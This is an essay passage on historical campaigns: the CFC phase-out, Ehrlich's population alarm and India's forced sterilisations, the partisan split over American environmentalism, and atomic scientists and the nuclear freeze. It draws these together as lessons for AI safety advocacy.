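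Many consumers stopped buying spray cans before Congress acted, which was easy when they could use a pump or a roll-on deodorant instead. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would give up CFC propellants, and other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays and New York required labels on them. By the time federal agencies banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, the market was already shrinking.

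The ban made the remaining CFC business less profitable. American producers had too many factories, and prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. Meanwhile, European governments rejected a ban, and European companies kept selling CFCs for sprays.

The campaign then stalled. In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the limits to other uses, and DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against them. The public had lost interest once CFC sprays were gone. The Reagan administration disliked regulation, and the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss sharply, to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental law group, kept the issue alive by suing the EPA for failing to act on its own finding that CFCs were dangerous. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the settlement required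 the agency to decide about domestic production by 1986. The administration knew that limits at home without a treaty would put American companies at a disadvantage.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which promised cooperation on ozone research but no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists the convention among the results of the ozone hole, but the convention came first. The page is right that the hole was a highly relevant warning, since it was a case of the harm scientists had feared. But they had predicted a slow thinning, and nobody had expected so large a loss so soon. The hole was an unusual trigger event because it killed nobody immediately and most people could see it only in satellite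 pictures.

In September 1986, DuPont changed its position and supported an international limit on CFCs. Two of its scientists had calculated that if production kept growing, almost every scenario led to serious ozone loss. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. They signed before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. Research flights there that season produced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible, and in March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was also falling over the northern hemisphere. Within about a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

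Countries then tightened the treaty. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries, which had done little to cause the problem and might otherwise have stayed out. The United States moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995. Later amendments covered more chemicals, including hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Courthouse News reported that American appliance makers supported a law to phase down HFCs. Enforcement has been imperfect. The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* describes how scientists noticed a rise in emissions of one banned CFC and investigators traced much of it towards China. Those emissions have since dropped, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close in the 2060s.

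### Why the producers could agree

DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed company officials, think profit was at least as important. By 1986 ordinary CFCs earned little. DuPont had already identified some alternatives, which would sell for five to ten times as much and were so hard to make that only a few large chemical companies could compete. But no customer would pay those prices while cheap CFCs were available. An international limit on CFCs would create a market for the alternatives that DuPont could not have created alone.

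This explains why DuPont could accept a treaty better than it explains the timing. The company had known about the substitutes since the late 1970s but still lobbied against regulation in 1980. By 1986, scientists had discovered the ozone hole and made new calculations, and DuPont faced the prospect of strict American limits that would not bind its European rivals. The movement's lawsuit had helped create the threat of those limits, and its consumer campaign had helped make CFCs a poor business. Atmospheric scientists, including some in government and at DuPont itself, formed an epistemic community that could bring each new result to decision-makers. A treaty as early as 1987 seems unlikely without the discovery of the hole, but governments would have been less prepared to respond to that discovery without the previous decade of campaigning.

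Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated the industry, which made agreement easier because negotiators knew whose consent they needed. Switching cost everyone else little, because CFCs were a small part of a refrigerator's price and manufacturers could replace them when they introduced new models. Electronics companies did even better than DuPont had expected, by replacing CFC solvents with water-based cleaning or no longer cleaning their circuit boards. DuPont lost some of its most profitable sales as a result.

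Maxwell and Briscoe call such an alliance a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and recommend looking for companies that would gain from a regulation. They warned in 1997 that climate change would be harder, since the costs of acting would fall heavily on particular industries. Any technology whose makers have no safer product to sell instead presents the same difficulty. Having few producers helps only if at least one of them can expect to do well under the new rules.

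### Famine forecasts and forced sterilisation

In 1968 the Sierra Club, one of the country's oldest conservation groups, published *The Population Bomb* with a commercial press. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist known for his work on butterflies, wrote it with his wife Anne. Mann (2018), in *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, quotes its opening, "The battle to feed all of humanity is over", and its forecast that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The book sold millions of copies. Ehrlich also co-founded a campaign group, Zero Population Growth, and in April 1970, just before the first Earth Day, he spoke for more than an hour on the *Tonight Show*. Mann puts the audience in the tens of millions.

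The forecast was badly wrong. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, and food production grew faster than population. War and government failures caused much of the harm from those famines. Evidence against the forecast was beginning to appear as the book went to press. In March 1968 the head of the American aid agency coined the phrase "Green Revolution" for the rapid spread of high-yielding wheat and rice in Asia. Ehrlich later bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become scarcer and more expensive between 1980 and 1990, but all five fell in price.

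Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren expressed their view as a formula in 1971: I = P × A × T, where I is environmental impact, P is population, A is consumption per person and T is the damage done per unit of consumption. Danny Dorling's *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) objects that A is total consumption divided by population, so P cancels out and only total consumption and technology matter. The algebra is correct, but population still matters because more people usually consume more in total. A better objection is that the three terms affect one another. As people grow richer, they tend to have fewer children and can pay for cleaner technology, so the formula is a poor guide to what happens when a country develops.

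EBSCO's *The Population Bomb Is Published* notes that Ehrlich recommended compulsory sterilisation for India and called it "coercion in a good cause". An Indian minister had suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, and Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to do it and sent helicopters and surgical instruments. After Ehrlich died in March 2026, a leading scientific journal praised him as a visionary. Demsas (2026) complained in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that the tribute had left out his support for compulsory sterilisation.

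Something close to the minister's proposal happened a few years later. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his main projects and pushed officials to meet quotas. Some poor people received land or money for having the operation. Others lost wages, ration cards or licences if they refused, and in some places the police rounded men up. The government sterilised 6.2 million men in 1976 alone, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. *The long shadow of Paul Ehrlich's 'Population Bomb'*, in the Manchester Times, estimates that about 8 million people were sterilised during the whole emergency, though nobody knows how many consented. An official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths linked to the operations.

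Dorling writes that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged India's sterilisation programmes and China's one-child policy. For India, other Westerners probably mattered much more, and most of their involvement began before the Ehrlichs published *The Population Bomb*. Prakash recounts in *The Emergency Package* that the Ford Foundation had worked on family planning in India since the 1950s, and that by the mid-1960s its office there was the largest any foreign foundation had anywhere. Its representative, Douglas Ensminger, designed and paid for large programmes. Breakthrough Journal's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* describes his aim as making population control part of the machinery of the Indian state. During the droughts of 1965 and 1966, President Lyndon Johnson held back food aid partly to press India on birth control. The World Bank lent India $66 million for sterilisation in the 1970s,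 according to the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors philanthropy.

Members of India's elite had their own worries about population, dating from the 1930s, and the government made family planning national policy in the early 1950s. In *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, the historian Rebecca Williams used the inquiry's archive to study why sterilisation became so important during the emergency. She concludes that Gandhi's government saw it as a technical fix for poverty, a view made possible by development experts who already treated population control as a condition of economic growth. Western funders had done much to establish that belief and to build the clinics and target systems that officials then used. But the Gandhis themselves decided to use force on such a scale, and no foundation had arranged the suspension of democracy on which that decision depended.

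So Western advocates and funders bear a substantial share of the responsibility. Without them, India would probably still have had a family planning programme, but a smaller one with less emphasis on numerical targets. They also mostly passed up chances to object. When Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited in November 1976, near the height of the campaign, he praised the government's political will. Indian voters removed Gandhi from office in March 1977, and Malkin reported for *Time*, in *The Issue that Inflamed India*, that sterilisation was the main reason she lost.

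The link to China is weaker. The one-child policy of 1980 to 2015 owed more to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had come across European computer models of population and resources in 1978. Those models reflected the same Western alarm, but Chinese leaders already had a strict birth-planning campaign and needed little encouragement. Officials enforced the policy with fines, forced abortions and compulsory sterilisation.

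Dorling credits the Ehrlichs' work with helping to make contraception and abortion more widely available, but adds that Ehrlich never expressed regret about the coercion. Population growth could be slowed without force. Thailand's birth rate fell by more than half between the late 1960s and the late 1980s through a largely voluntary programme, and Bangladesh's also fell steeply. But to people who believed that hundreds of millions were certain to starve, compulsory surgery could look like the lesser evil, and they rarely faced the surgery themselves. In 1983 the United Nations gave its first Population Award jointly to Indira Gandhi and to Qian Xinzhong, China's minister for family planning, whose officials sterilised about 20 million people that year.

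## How American environmentalism became partisan

In 1990 more than 70% of Republicans and more than 70% of Democrats thought the federal government spent too little on the environment. Over the next twenty years Democratic support barely changed, while Republican support fell steeply. Jeffrey Heninger studied this split for AI Impacts in 2024, hoping to learn how AI campaigners could avoid a similar one. The resulting report, *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, attributes the split to particular people's choices, including environmentalists' failure to seek Republican allies. Political scientists have studied the split for longer, and their findings support some of Heninger's advice more strongly than they support the report's account of the history.

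### The polling record

The longest record comes from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans the same question about environmental spending since 1973. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* reports that in the late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want more spending. By its account, concern rose in both parties during the 1980s, but faster among Republicans, and the gap had closed by the end of the decade. The Society Pages, a sociology site, describes the gap in the same data as steady until 1990, but both accounts show it growing after that. Gallup's questions, which start later, show a gap of 15 points in 1997 and more than 50 in 2021.

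Between 1997 and 2008, the partisan gap on climate change widened mostly because more Democrats came to believe that its effects had begun. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh report in *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (2016) that 48% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats told Gallup in 1997 that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, the figures were 42% and 76%. Republican belief fell sharply only after Barack Obama's election, to 29% in 2010, and recovered to 41% by 2016.

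Few issues divide Democrats and Republicans as much as the environment. Gallup asked about 24 issues in 2023, and the choice between protecting the environment and developing energy tied with government health care for the largest partisan gap. In a Pew survey the same year, the parties differed by 47 points on whether protecting the environment should be a top priority and by 46 on climate change, about ten points more than on any other issue.

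The United States is also unusually divided over climate change for a rich country. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 rich countries whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change. The gap between left and right was almost twice as large in the United States as in any other country surveyed. Seven countries had no significant gap, including France and South Korea, where party conflict is fierce on other subjects.

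Neither environmentalism nor strong partisanship produces a split like the American one everywhere, but Heninger is too quick to infer from this that the split must come from individual decisions. The United States has a large fossil fuel industry, two dominant parties and privately financed elections, and France has none of these, so the difference could be structural. Heninger's example of Britain's Conservatives as a party that stayed green has also weakened, because in October 2025 their leader promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which only a handful of MPs had opposed in 2008.

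The agreement of the late 1980s may not have been normal either. Konisky, Milyo and Richardson, in *Environmental Policy Attitudes*, think support for environmental spending peaked then because people were reacting to Ronald Reagan's cuts. Research described in Washington State University's *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House* found that Republicans become less supportive of such spending when a Democrat becomes president, because they expect too much regulation, and more supportive again under a Republican. Some of the gap between the parties would therefore have opened under Bill Clinton whatever environmentalists did. The same effect should have narrowed the gap under George W. Bush, but on climate change it nearly tripled.

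### Gore, the energy tax and Kyoto

Heninger's history begins with evidence that conservatives could accept environmental treaties. Farber's *The Conservative as Environmentalist* recounts that Reagan took office hostile to regulation but later personally championed the ozone agreement. The Senate approved it unanimously. In 1992, under George H. W. Bush, the Senate approved the United Nations framework treaty on climate change without a roll-call vote.

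By then climate scientists and environmentalists had found a champion in Al Gore. Gore had taken classes from Roger Revelle, one of the first scientists to study global warming, and as a young Democratic congressman he held hearings to fight Reagan's cuts to climate research. In the hot, dry summer of 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress he was "99 percent certain" that warming had begun. Environmental groups took up climate change as a cause that could unite their campaigns on forests, air pollution and energy. The new cause also drew them away from local problems such as smog in Los Angeles. The national parties often had no position on these problems, and neighbours could work together on them however they voted.

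Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies organised at about the same time, founding the Global Climate Coalition in 1989. They spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before it disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks, some funded by the industry, argued that the science was uncertain and that cutting emissions would damage the economy. The first, the Marshall Institute, began publishing on climate change in 1991, but most of the others took no public position until 1996 or 1997. Heninger thinks environmentalists could have won some of them over before then.

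Clinton made Gore his vice president, and in 1993 they proposed a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs) of heat. *Taxes* (1993), in the libertarian magazine Reason, which opposed the plan, gives the rates as 60 cents per million BTUs for oil and 26 cents for coal, natural gas, nuclear and hydroelectric power. Coal releases the most carbon dioxide per unit of heat and nuclear power almost none, so taxing them at the same rate would do little for the climate. The EPA expected the tax to cut pollution by tenths of a percent. Dower and Morgenstern (1998), in *Energy taxation in the United States*, point out that reducing carbon dioxide was only one of its purposes, and another was to shrink the budget deficit.

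Industries asked for exemptions from the tax, and each exemption the administration granted encouraged other industries to ask. The House passed the tax narrowly, but the Senate replaced it with a small tax on petrol. Republicans used the House vote against Democrats in 1994 and won the chamber for the first time in forty years, though a well-run national campaign and anger over gun control also helped them.

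The second defeat was more predictable. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 to reject any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones. That December Gore flew to Kyoto to rescue the negotiations, which produced exactly such a treaty. The administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate.

*American Opinion on Global Warming* (Krosnick, Visser and Holbrook, 1998) compared surveys of Americans taken before and after the public debate over Kyoto in autumn 1997. Overall opinion hardly changed, because strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position while strong Republicans moved away from it, and the two shifts cancelled out. This before-and-after comparison is the best evidence in Heninger's account that a political fight can split the public. However, a president and his opponents started this fight, not environmental groups.

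### What the split cost

Heninger's *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, published by AI Impacts, does not find that partisanship brought the movement attention or a party determined to act. Total support for environmental spending fell after 1990 as Republican support declined, and answers to Gallup's main climate questions were roughly flat from 2001 to 2021. Heninger also counted major environmental laws since 1945, using two official lists and adding important amendments and precursors from Wikipedia, and found that most date from the 1960s to the 1980s. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but the United States has never ratified four that it signed between 1989 and 2001.

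The count is some evidence, but Congress also had less left to do after passing the laws of the 1970s. Heninger's list of core statutes also omits the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate programme in American history, which passed without any Republican votes. A party that had adopted the cause could therefore do a great deal when it had the votes. But Republicans repealed much of the programme in 2025. Such reversals are the clearest harm from partisanship, because companies and foreign governments cannot plan around promises that last only four years. Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol and Bush abandoned it. Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again.

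### Did environmentalists cause it?

One critic recommended rejecting Heninger's report in a mock conference review. The critic objected that Heninger rules out other explanations one by one and blames whatever is left, yet says very little about what environmental groups did in the early 1990s, unless Clinton and Gore count as part of the movement. The critic also objected that Heninger doesn't say what the groups should have done instead, or what would have happened if they had. The critic suspects that the split was unavoidable because environmentalists and fossil fuel companies were each strong enough to win over a major party. They clashed in the 1990s because that was when politicians first proposed measures that would seriously hurt the companies. Without Gore, perhaps neither party would have tried to act. He lost the presidency in 2000 by 537 votes in Florida, so backing him may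 have been a good bet that failed.

Voting records in Congress support the critic on timing. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol 2018) uses scores from the League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group that rates legislators from 0 to 100 on their environmental votes. Democrats scored higher on average than Republicans from the first ratings, for 1969 and 1970, and the gap widened gradually over decades. The gap between the parties' politicians was therefore already growing before their voters split after 1990.

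Karol also tests whether the parties split because they came to represent different places. In the early 1970s Democrats' constituencies had slightly more energy and mining workers than Republicans', but by 2015 Republicans' had three times as many. If geography were the main cause, two senators from the same state should vote alike whatever their party. Karol finds that in states with one senator from each party, the two disagreed about as much as Democrats and Republicans in the whole Senate.

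Karol argues that interest groups join parties and then pull them further apart. Business and farm lobbies had long been close to Republicans, which made it easier for Democrats to adopt green positions. In 1990 oil and gas companies already gave 62% of their donations to Republicans, while banks split theirs almost evenly. Environmental groups also took sides early. The League called Jimmy Carter "outstanding" and Gerald Ford "hopeless" in 1976 and endorsed Carter in 1980, and the Sierra Club endorsed the Democrat Walter Mondale in 1984. Heninger dates the Sierra Club's presidential endorsements to the 1990s or later. The earlier date gives the critic some of the missing evidence that the movement chose a party, but it weakens the link between that choice and the later partisan split, because Republican voters grew greener for several years after those endorsements.

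Environmentalists also worked with Republicans. The Environmental Defense Fund helped George H. W. Bush's White House design a trading scheme for the pollution that causes acid rain, and the Senate passed it in 1990 by 89 votes to 10. A former environmental lobbyist, replying to Heninger, recalled working closely with conservative think tanks in the 1990s and winning some battles. By 2001, many of the partners on both sides had decided that cooperation put their reputations, donations and access at risk.

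Newt Gingrich's record shows how hard such allies were to keep. Gingrich, who led the Republicans to victory in 1994, had taught a course on the environment in the early 1970s and, according to *Barbarians at the Gate*, belonged to the Sierra Club from 1984 to 1990. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1996), an opponent mocked him for falling from a League score of 66% to zero, though a Speaker of the House seldom votes. After the party's attempt to weaken environmental laws proved unpopular, High Country News reported, Gingrich told reporters that the party had "mishandled the environment all spring and summer". In 2008 he appeared with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change. Three years later, while running for the Republican nomination, he said making the advertisement was the dumbest thing he had done in recent years.

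Most voters learn which side to take from people like Gingrich and Gore. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news closely were more sceptical about climate change than those who did not. Following the news made no difference to their views on evolution, another subject on which conservatives often doubt scientists, but one that politicians rarely discuss. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 polls with an analysis of news coverage and an experiment on 3,000 people. They found that Republicans' scepticism was associated especially with messages from Democratic leaders, so Republicans seem to have learned what to reject from their opponents.

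In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula add that there is little evidence that the industry's misinformation reached the public directly. It could still have influenced the public by reaching Republican politicians whom the public then followed. Dunlap and colleagues emphasise this route, along with the wealthy donors who pushed the party to the right. They also note that Republican leaders met on the night of Obama's inauguration to plan how to undermine him, which made his early attempts at cooperation futile.

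The critic is probably right that a fight was coming and that most of the industry's allies would be Republicans. But a clash of interests does not have to follow party lines so closely. The energy tax failed in a Democratic-controlled Senate, largely because David Boren, a Democrat from oil-producing Oklahoma, refused to support it. Without Gore's prominence or the Kyoto debate, the partisan gap might have stayed closer to what is usual for American political issues. Environmental groups could have influenced that only slightly.

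### Which advice survives

AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* compares the AI safety movement of 2024 to environmentalism in the 1960s, when most people had not yet made up their minds. Heninger warns against learning too much from one case, then recommends the following:

- Make allies in both parties, and do not give up on one of them when a split begins.
- Avoid badly designed bills that are likely to lose.
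- Stay out of unrelated controversies.
- Work on local issues where possible.
- Be honest about uncertainty, and keep factual claims separate from policy proposals.

The advice about allies holds even if Heninger is wrong about the 1990s. If voters take cues from politicians they dislike as well as those they like, a cause whose only famous advocate belongs to one party will repel the other party's voters. Having some Republicans who will speak for a group in public and survive their next primary matters more than how many friendly Republicans the group knows. Companies with something to gain can make that easier. Karol reports that renewable energy producers gave 36% of their 2016 donations to Republicans, while environmental donors gave 3%. In 2022, although the parties were as divided as ever, the Senate ratified an international agreement to phase down HFCs by 69 votes to 27, with American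 manufacturers in favour.

Careful drafting is hard, because much of the energy tax's bad design was meant to win support. A tax based on carbon would have hit coal hardest and alienated Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a powerful Democratic senator. The lower rate on coal was partly meant to please him. The lesson from Kyoto is simpler, because the administration agreed to a treaty that did not meet conditions the Senate had announced five months earlier.

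Heninger has little evidence on whether taking up unrelated causes made environmentalism partisan. Many environmental groups now take positions on issues such as abortion, but Heninger could not establish when most of them started, and they may have done so because Republicans had already left. The suffragists' alliance with the temperance movement brought them a mass membership but also the liquor industry's opposition, so a second cause can help a movement as well as hurt it. Working locally seems to reduce partisan divisions, but it offers little to people working on global problems such as climate change or a potential catastrophe from advanced technology.

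There are better reasons to be honest than preventing a partisan split. Heninger cites research in which stating numerical uncertainty did not reduce people's trust. But accurate information did not bring the parties together in the 2011 polls Heninger also cites, where better-informed Democrats worried more about climate change and better-informed Republicans worried less.

Karol suggests that movements that have already become partisan try to move both parties in the same direction, even if the parties stay divided. American unions remained allied with Democrats in the 1950s, but President Eisenhower, a Republican, accepted them as permanent and appointed a union leader as secretary of labour. Republicans came close to a similar position on climate change in 2008, when their presidential nominee, John McCain, endorsed a national limit on emissions with tradable permits, but he abandoned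 it in the next Congress.

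## Atomic scientists and the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons

Scientists who had helped to build nuclear weapons were the first to campaign for their control. From 1945 they worked mainly through reports, lobbying and private meetings. In the early 1980s a mass movement took up the cause with marches and referendums. Ord calls concern about existential risk a natural generalisation of the anti-nuclear cause, which makes that cause the closest effective altruists have to a direct predecessor. Effective altruists can also use its history to compare an inside and an outside strategy aimed at the same weapons.

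### A warning from Chicago

In June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago wrote to the US government about the world after the war. The physicist James Franck chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard, who in 1939 had urged the government to start a bomb project. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union was so large that it almost certainly had uranium. The Chicago scientists thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level.

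The scientists wanted an international agreement, and feared that bombing Japan without warning would destroy other countries' trust in any American offer. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement looked unlikely, they thought the United States should delay even a demonstration, because the arms race would begin the next morning. They also insisted that any agreement include real inspections, since no country would stake its existence on other countries' signatures.

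The government's advisers kept to their plan. Four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, had told them that the four could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. But the Chicago group was right that the American monopoly would be short, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had persuaded President Truman that the monopoly would last much longer. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace Groves's influence to secrecy. He could dismiss critics by saying they had not seen what he had, and scientists who disagreed could not discuss the evidence freely.

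After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large part in running atomic energy. About thirty scientists went to Washington that autumn to oppose it, and they later backed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 strengthened the military's side, but Congress passed McMahon's bill that summer and created a civilian commission. This was the atomic scientists' clearest victory, though it did nothing to slow the production of weapons. The law kept strict secrecy, and the civilian commission went on to make warheads. The number of nuclear bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

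### The Baruch Plan

Scientists also shaped the first American proposal for international control. In early 1946 Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a country from cheating, so they proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a large head start if the agreement collapsed. The plan relied partly on "denaturing" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs, which is not technically possible.

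Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made it tougher by adding swift punishment for violators and removing the Security Council veto in atomic matters. His version began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States would have given up much. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a plan to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and to let each country punish its own violators. Only the United States had any bombs. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

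Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. The two powers distrusted each other, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mostly for propaganda. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, but it probably mattered little because the only real sanction against a great power would have been war. A more generous American offer might have failed too, since Stalin already had a bomb project. Even so, the scientists had helped persuade a government with a monopoly on the bomb to propose giving it up, which would have seemed absurd a few years earlier.

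The atomic scientists were less skilled at judging what other governments would accept. The diplomat George Kennan met some of them in 1946 and found them politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more achievable than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. Consistent with this, governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, a much weaker body than the one Oppenheimer had wanted, and later treaties each dealt with one part of the problem.

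### From Pugwash to the Soviet leadership

American scientists could lobby Congress, but they had no channel to the Soviet side until after Stalin's death. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists to meet to discuss the danger of nuclear war, and in July 1957 twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War gathered in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Pugwash conferences became regular private events, where participants spoke for themselves, not their governments.

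The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that such meetings changed Soviet policy, for example on missile defence. In 1964 American scientists told a Pugwash conference that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Soviet leaders found this odd at first, and as late as 1967 the premier, Alexei Kosygin, defended such systems as a way of saving lives. Soviet scientists who attended the meetings gradually accepted the argument and took it to officials. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

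Appealing to leaders through scientists suited the Soviet political system. Evangelista (2023) notes in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* that Soviet leaders' respect for scientists gave them privileged access, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups. Few people could reach the Soviet leadership, but once it accepted an idea, it did not have to win over voters or an independent legislature. In the United States, popular activism did more to encourage restraint.

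Evangelista cites an internal Soviet assessment from 1972 by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the 1963 ban on above-ground nuclear tests and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Millionshchikov valued the meetings because people who knew the problems well could inform their governments unofficially. But he led the Soviet Pugwash group and was reporting to the Academy of Sciences, so he had reason to make Pugwash look useful. Evangelista also lists other causes of restraint that gave both governments reasons to want limits, including the rough equality of the two arsenals, the cost of the arms race and Soviet memories of the Second World War. The scientists probably had more influence over which limits the governments considered, and how soon.

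### Forsberg's call

By the late 1970s arms control had become a subject for specialists. The SALT II treaty of 1979 set detailed ceilings on missiles and bombers, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never approved the treaty. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, spoke to American peace groups that wanted their own country to stop making nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that most Americans would agree if the groups asked both superpowers to stop. She had earlier wanted to add a demand to end military intervention abroad, but dropped it. She also left out nuclear power stations, which some of the groups opposed. In April 1980 Forsberg and three peace organisations published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze the testing,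 production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then larger organisations and the general public, and to enter electoral politics only around 1984. But activists in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, and it won in 59 of 62 towns. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, it passed in 30 of the 33 towns that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day. To keep the campaign respectable, its leaders put the national headquarters in St. Louis, far from the established peace groups of the East Coast.

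Reagan's officials unintentionally drew people to the freeze campaign by talking about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied for it in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and it lost only in Arizona. More than 18 million votes were cast, 60% of them in favour (Kroc Institute, 2025). These referendums were not binding, and California's passed by only 52% to 48%, but support averaged 72% in five national polls the next year. The Catholic bishops called for much the same halt in a pastoral letter, which worried the White House because Catholic voters had helped elect Reagan.

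The campaign won political support before it could make good use of it. The Democratic senator Edward Kennedy and the Republican Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, about two years ahead of Forsberg's schedule. Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, thinks the organisers had little choice but to go along. The resolution was non-binding, and from the start it left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. Amendments muddled its wording further before the House of Representatives passed it in May 1983. Later that month the House voted to fund the MX, a new missile that could carry ten warheads. The Senate rejected the resolution that autumn. In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, but Reagan beat their candidate, Walter Mondale, in 49 states.

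### Did the campaign change Reagan?

Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, thinks the freeze campaign influenced Reagan, who had opposed every earlier nuclear arms agreement. In April 1982, soon after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, with huge protests in Europe as well, he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan made both statements before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985.

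White House papers are good evidence that the freeze campaign changed what the Reagan administration said, but weaker evidence that it changed which weapons the administration built. Maar found an April 1982 memo in which William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another official recommended adopting "freeze language" to win over some of the movement's supporters. Reagan also attacked the movement and claimed that foreign agents had helped to start it, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

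The campaign may have helped a weapons programme. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him partly as an answer to the freeze. Maar argues that the proposal took away much of the movement's momentum, because Reagan could now promise safety from nuclear war without a freeze. But Reagan had been interested in missile defence for years, so he would probably have pursued it anyway.

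Other historians give more credit to Reagan, who had long hated nuclear weapons. Many conservatives credit his military build-up, which they say forced a nearly bankrupt Soviet Union to give in. Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, calls that story "conservative mythology". Several of the people who credit the movement also belonged to it. Abrams helped found an international group of anti-nuclear doctors, and Cortright led one of the main American peace organisations in the 1980s.

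The record on missiles in Europe does not fully support either side of the freeze debate. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles there if the Soviets scrapped theirs. According to History News Network, the State Department official Richard Burt told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea for this "zero option" had come from protesters' banners. Most observers thought Reagan expected the Soviets to refuse. They did refuse, and they walked out of the talks when the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983, so military pressure at first produced no agreement. In 1987, however, Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty on almost exactly the terms Reagan had offered, and the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,800 missiles while the United States destroyed about 850. Reagan had argued that a freeze would remove the Soviets' reason to negotiate, and a freeze in 1982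 would have left their missiles in place and given the Americans nothing comparable to trade.

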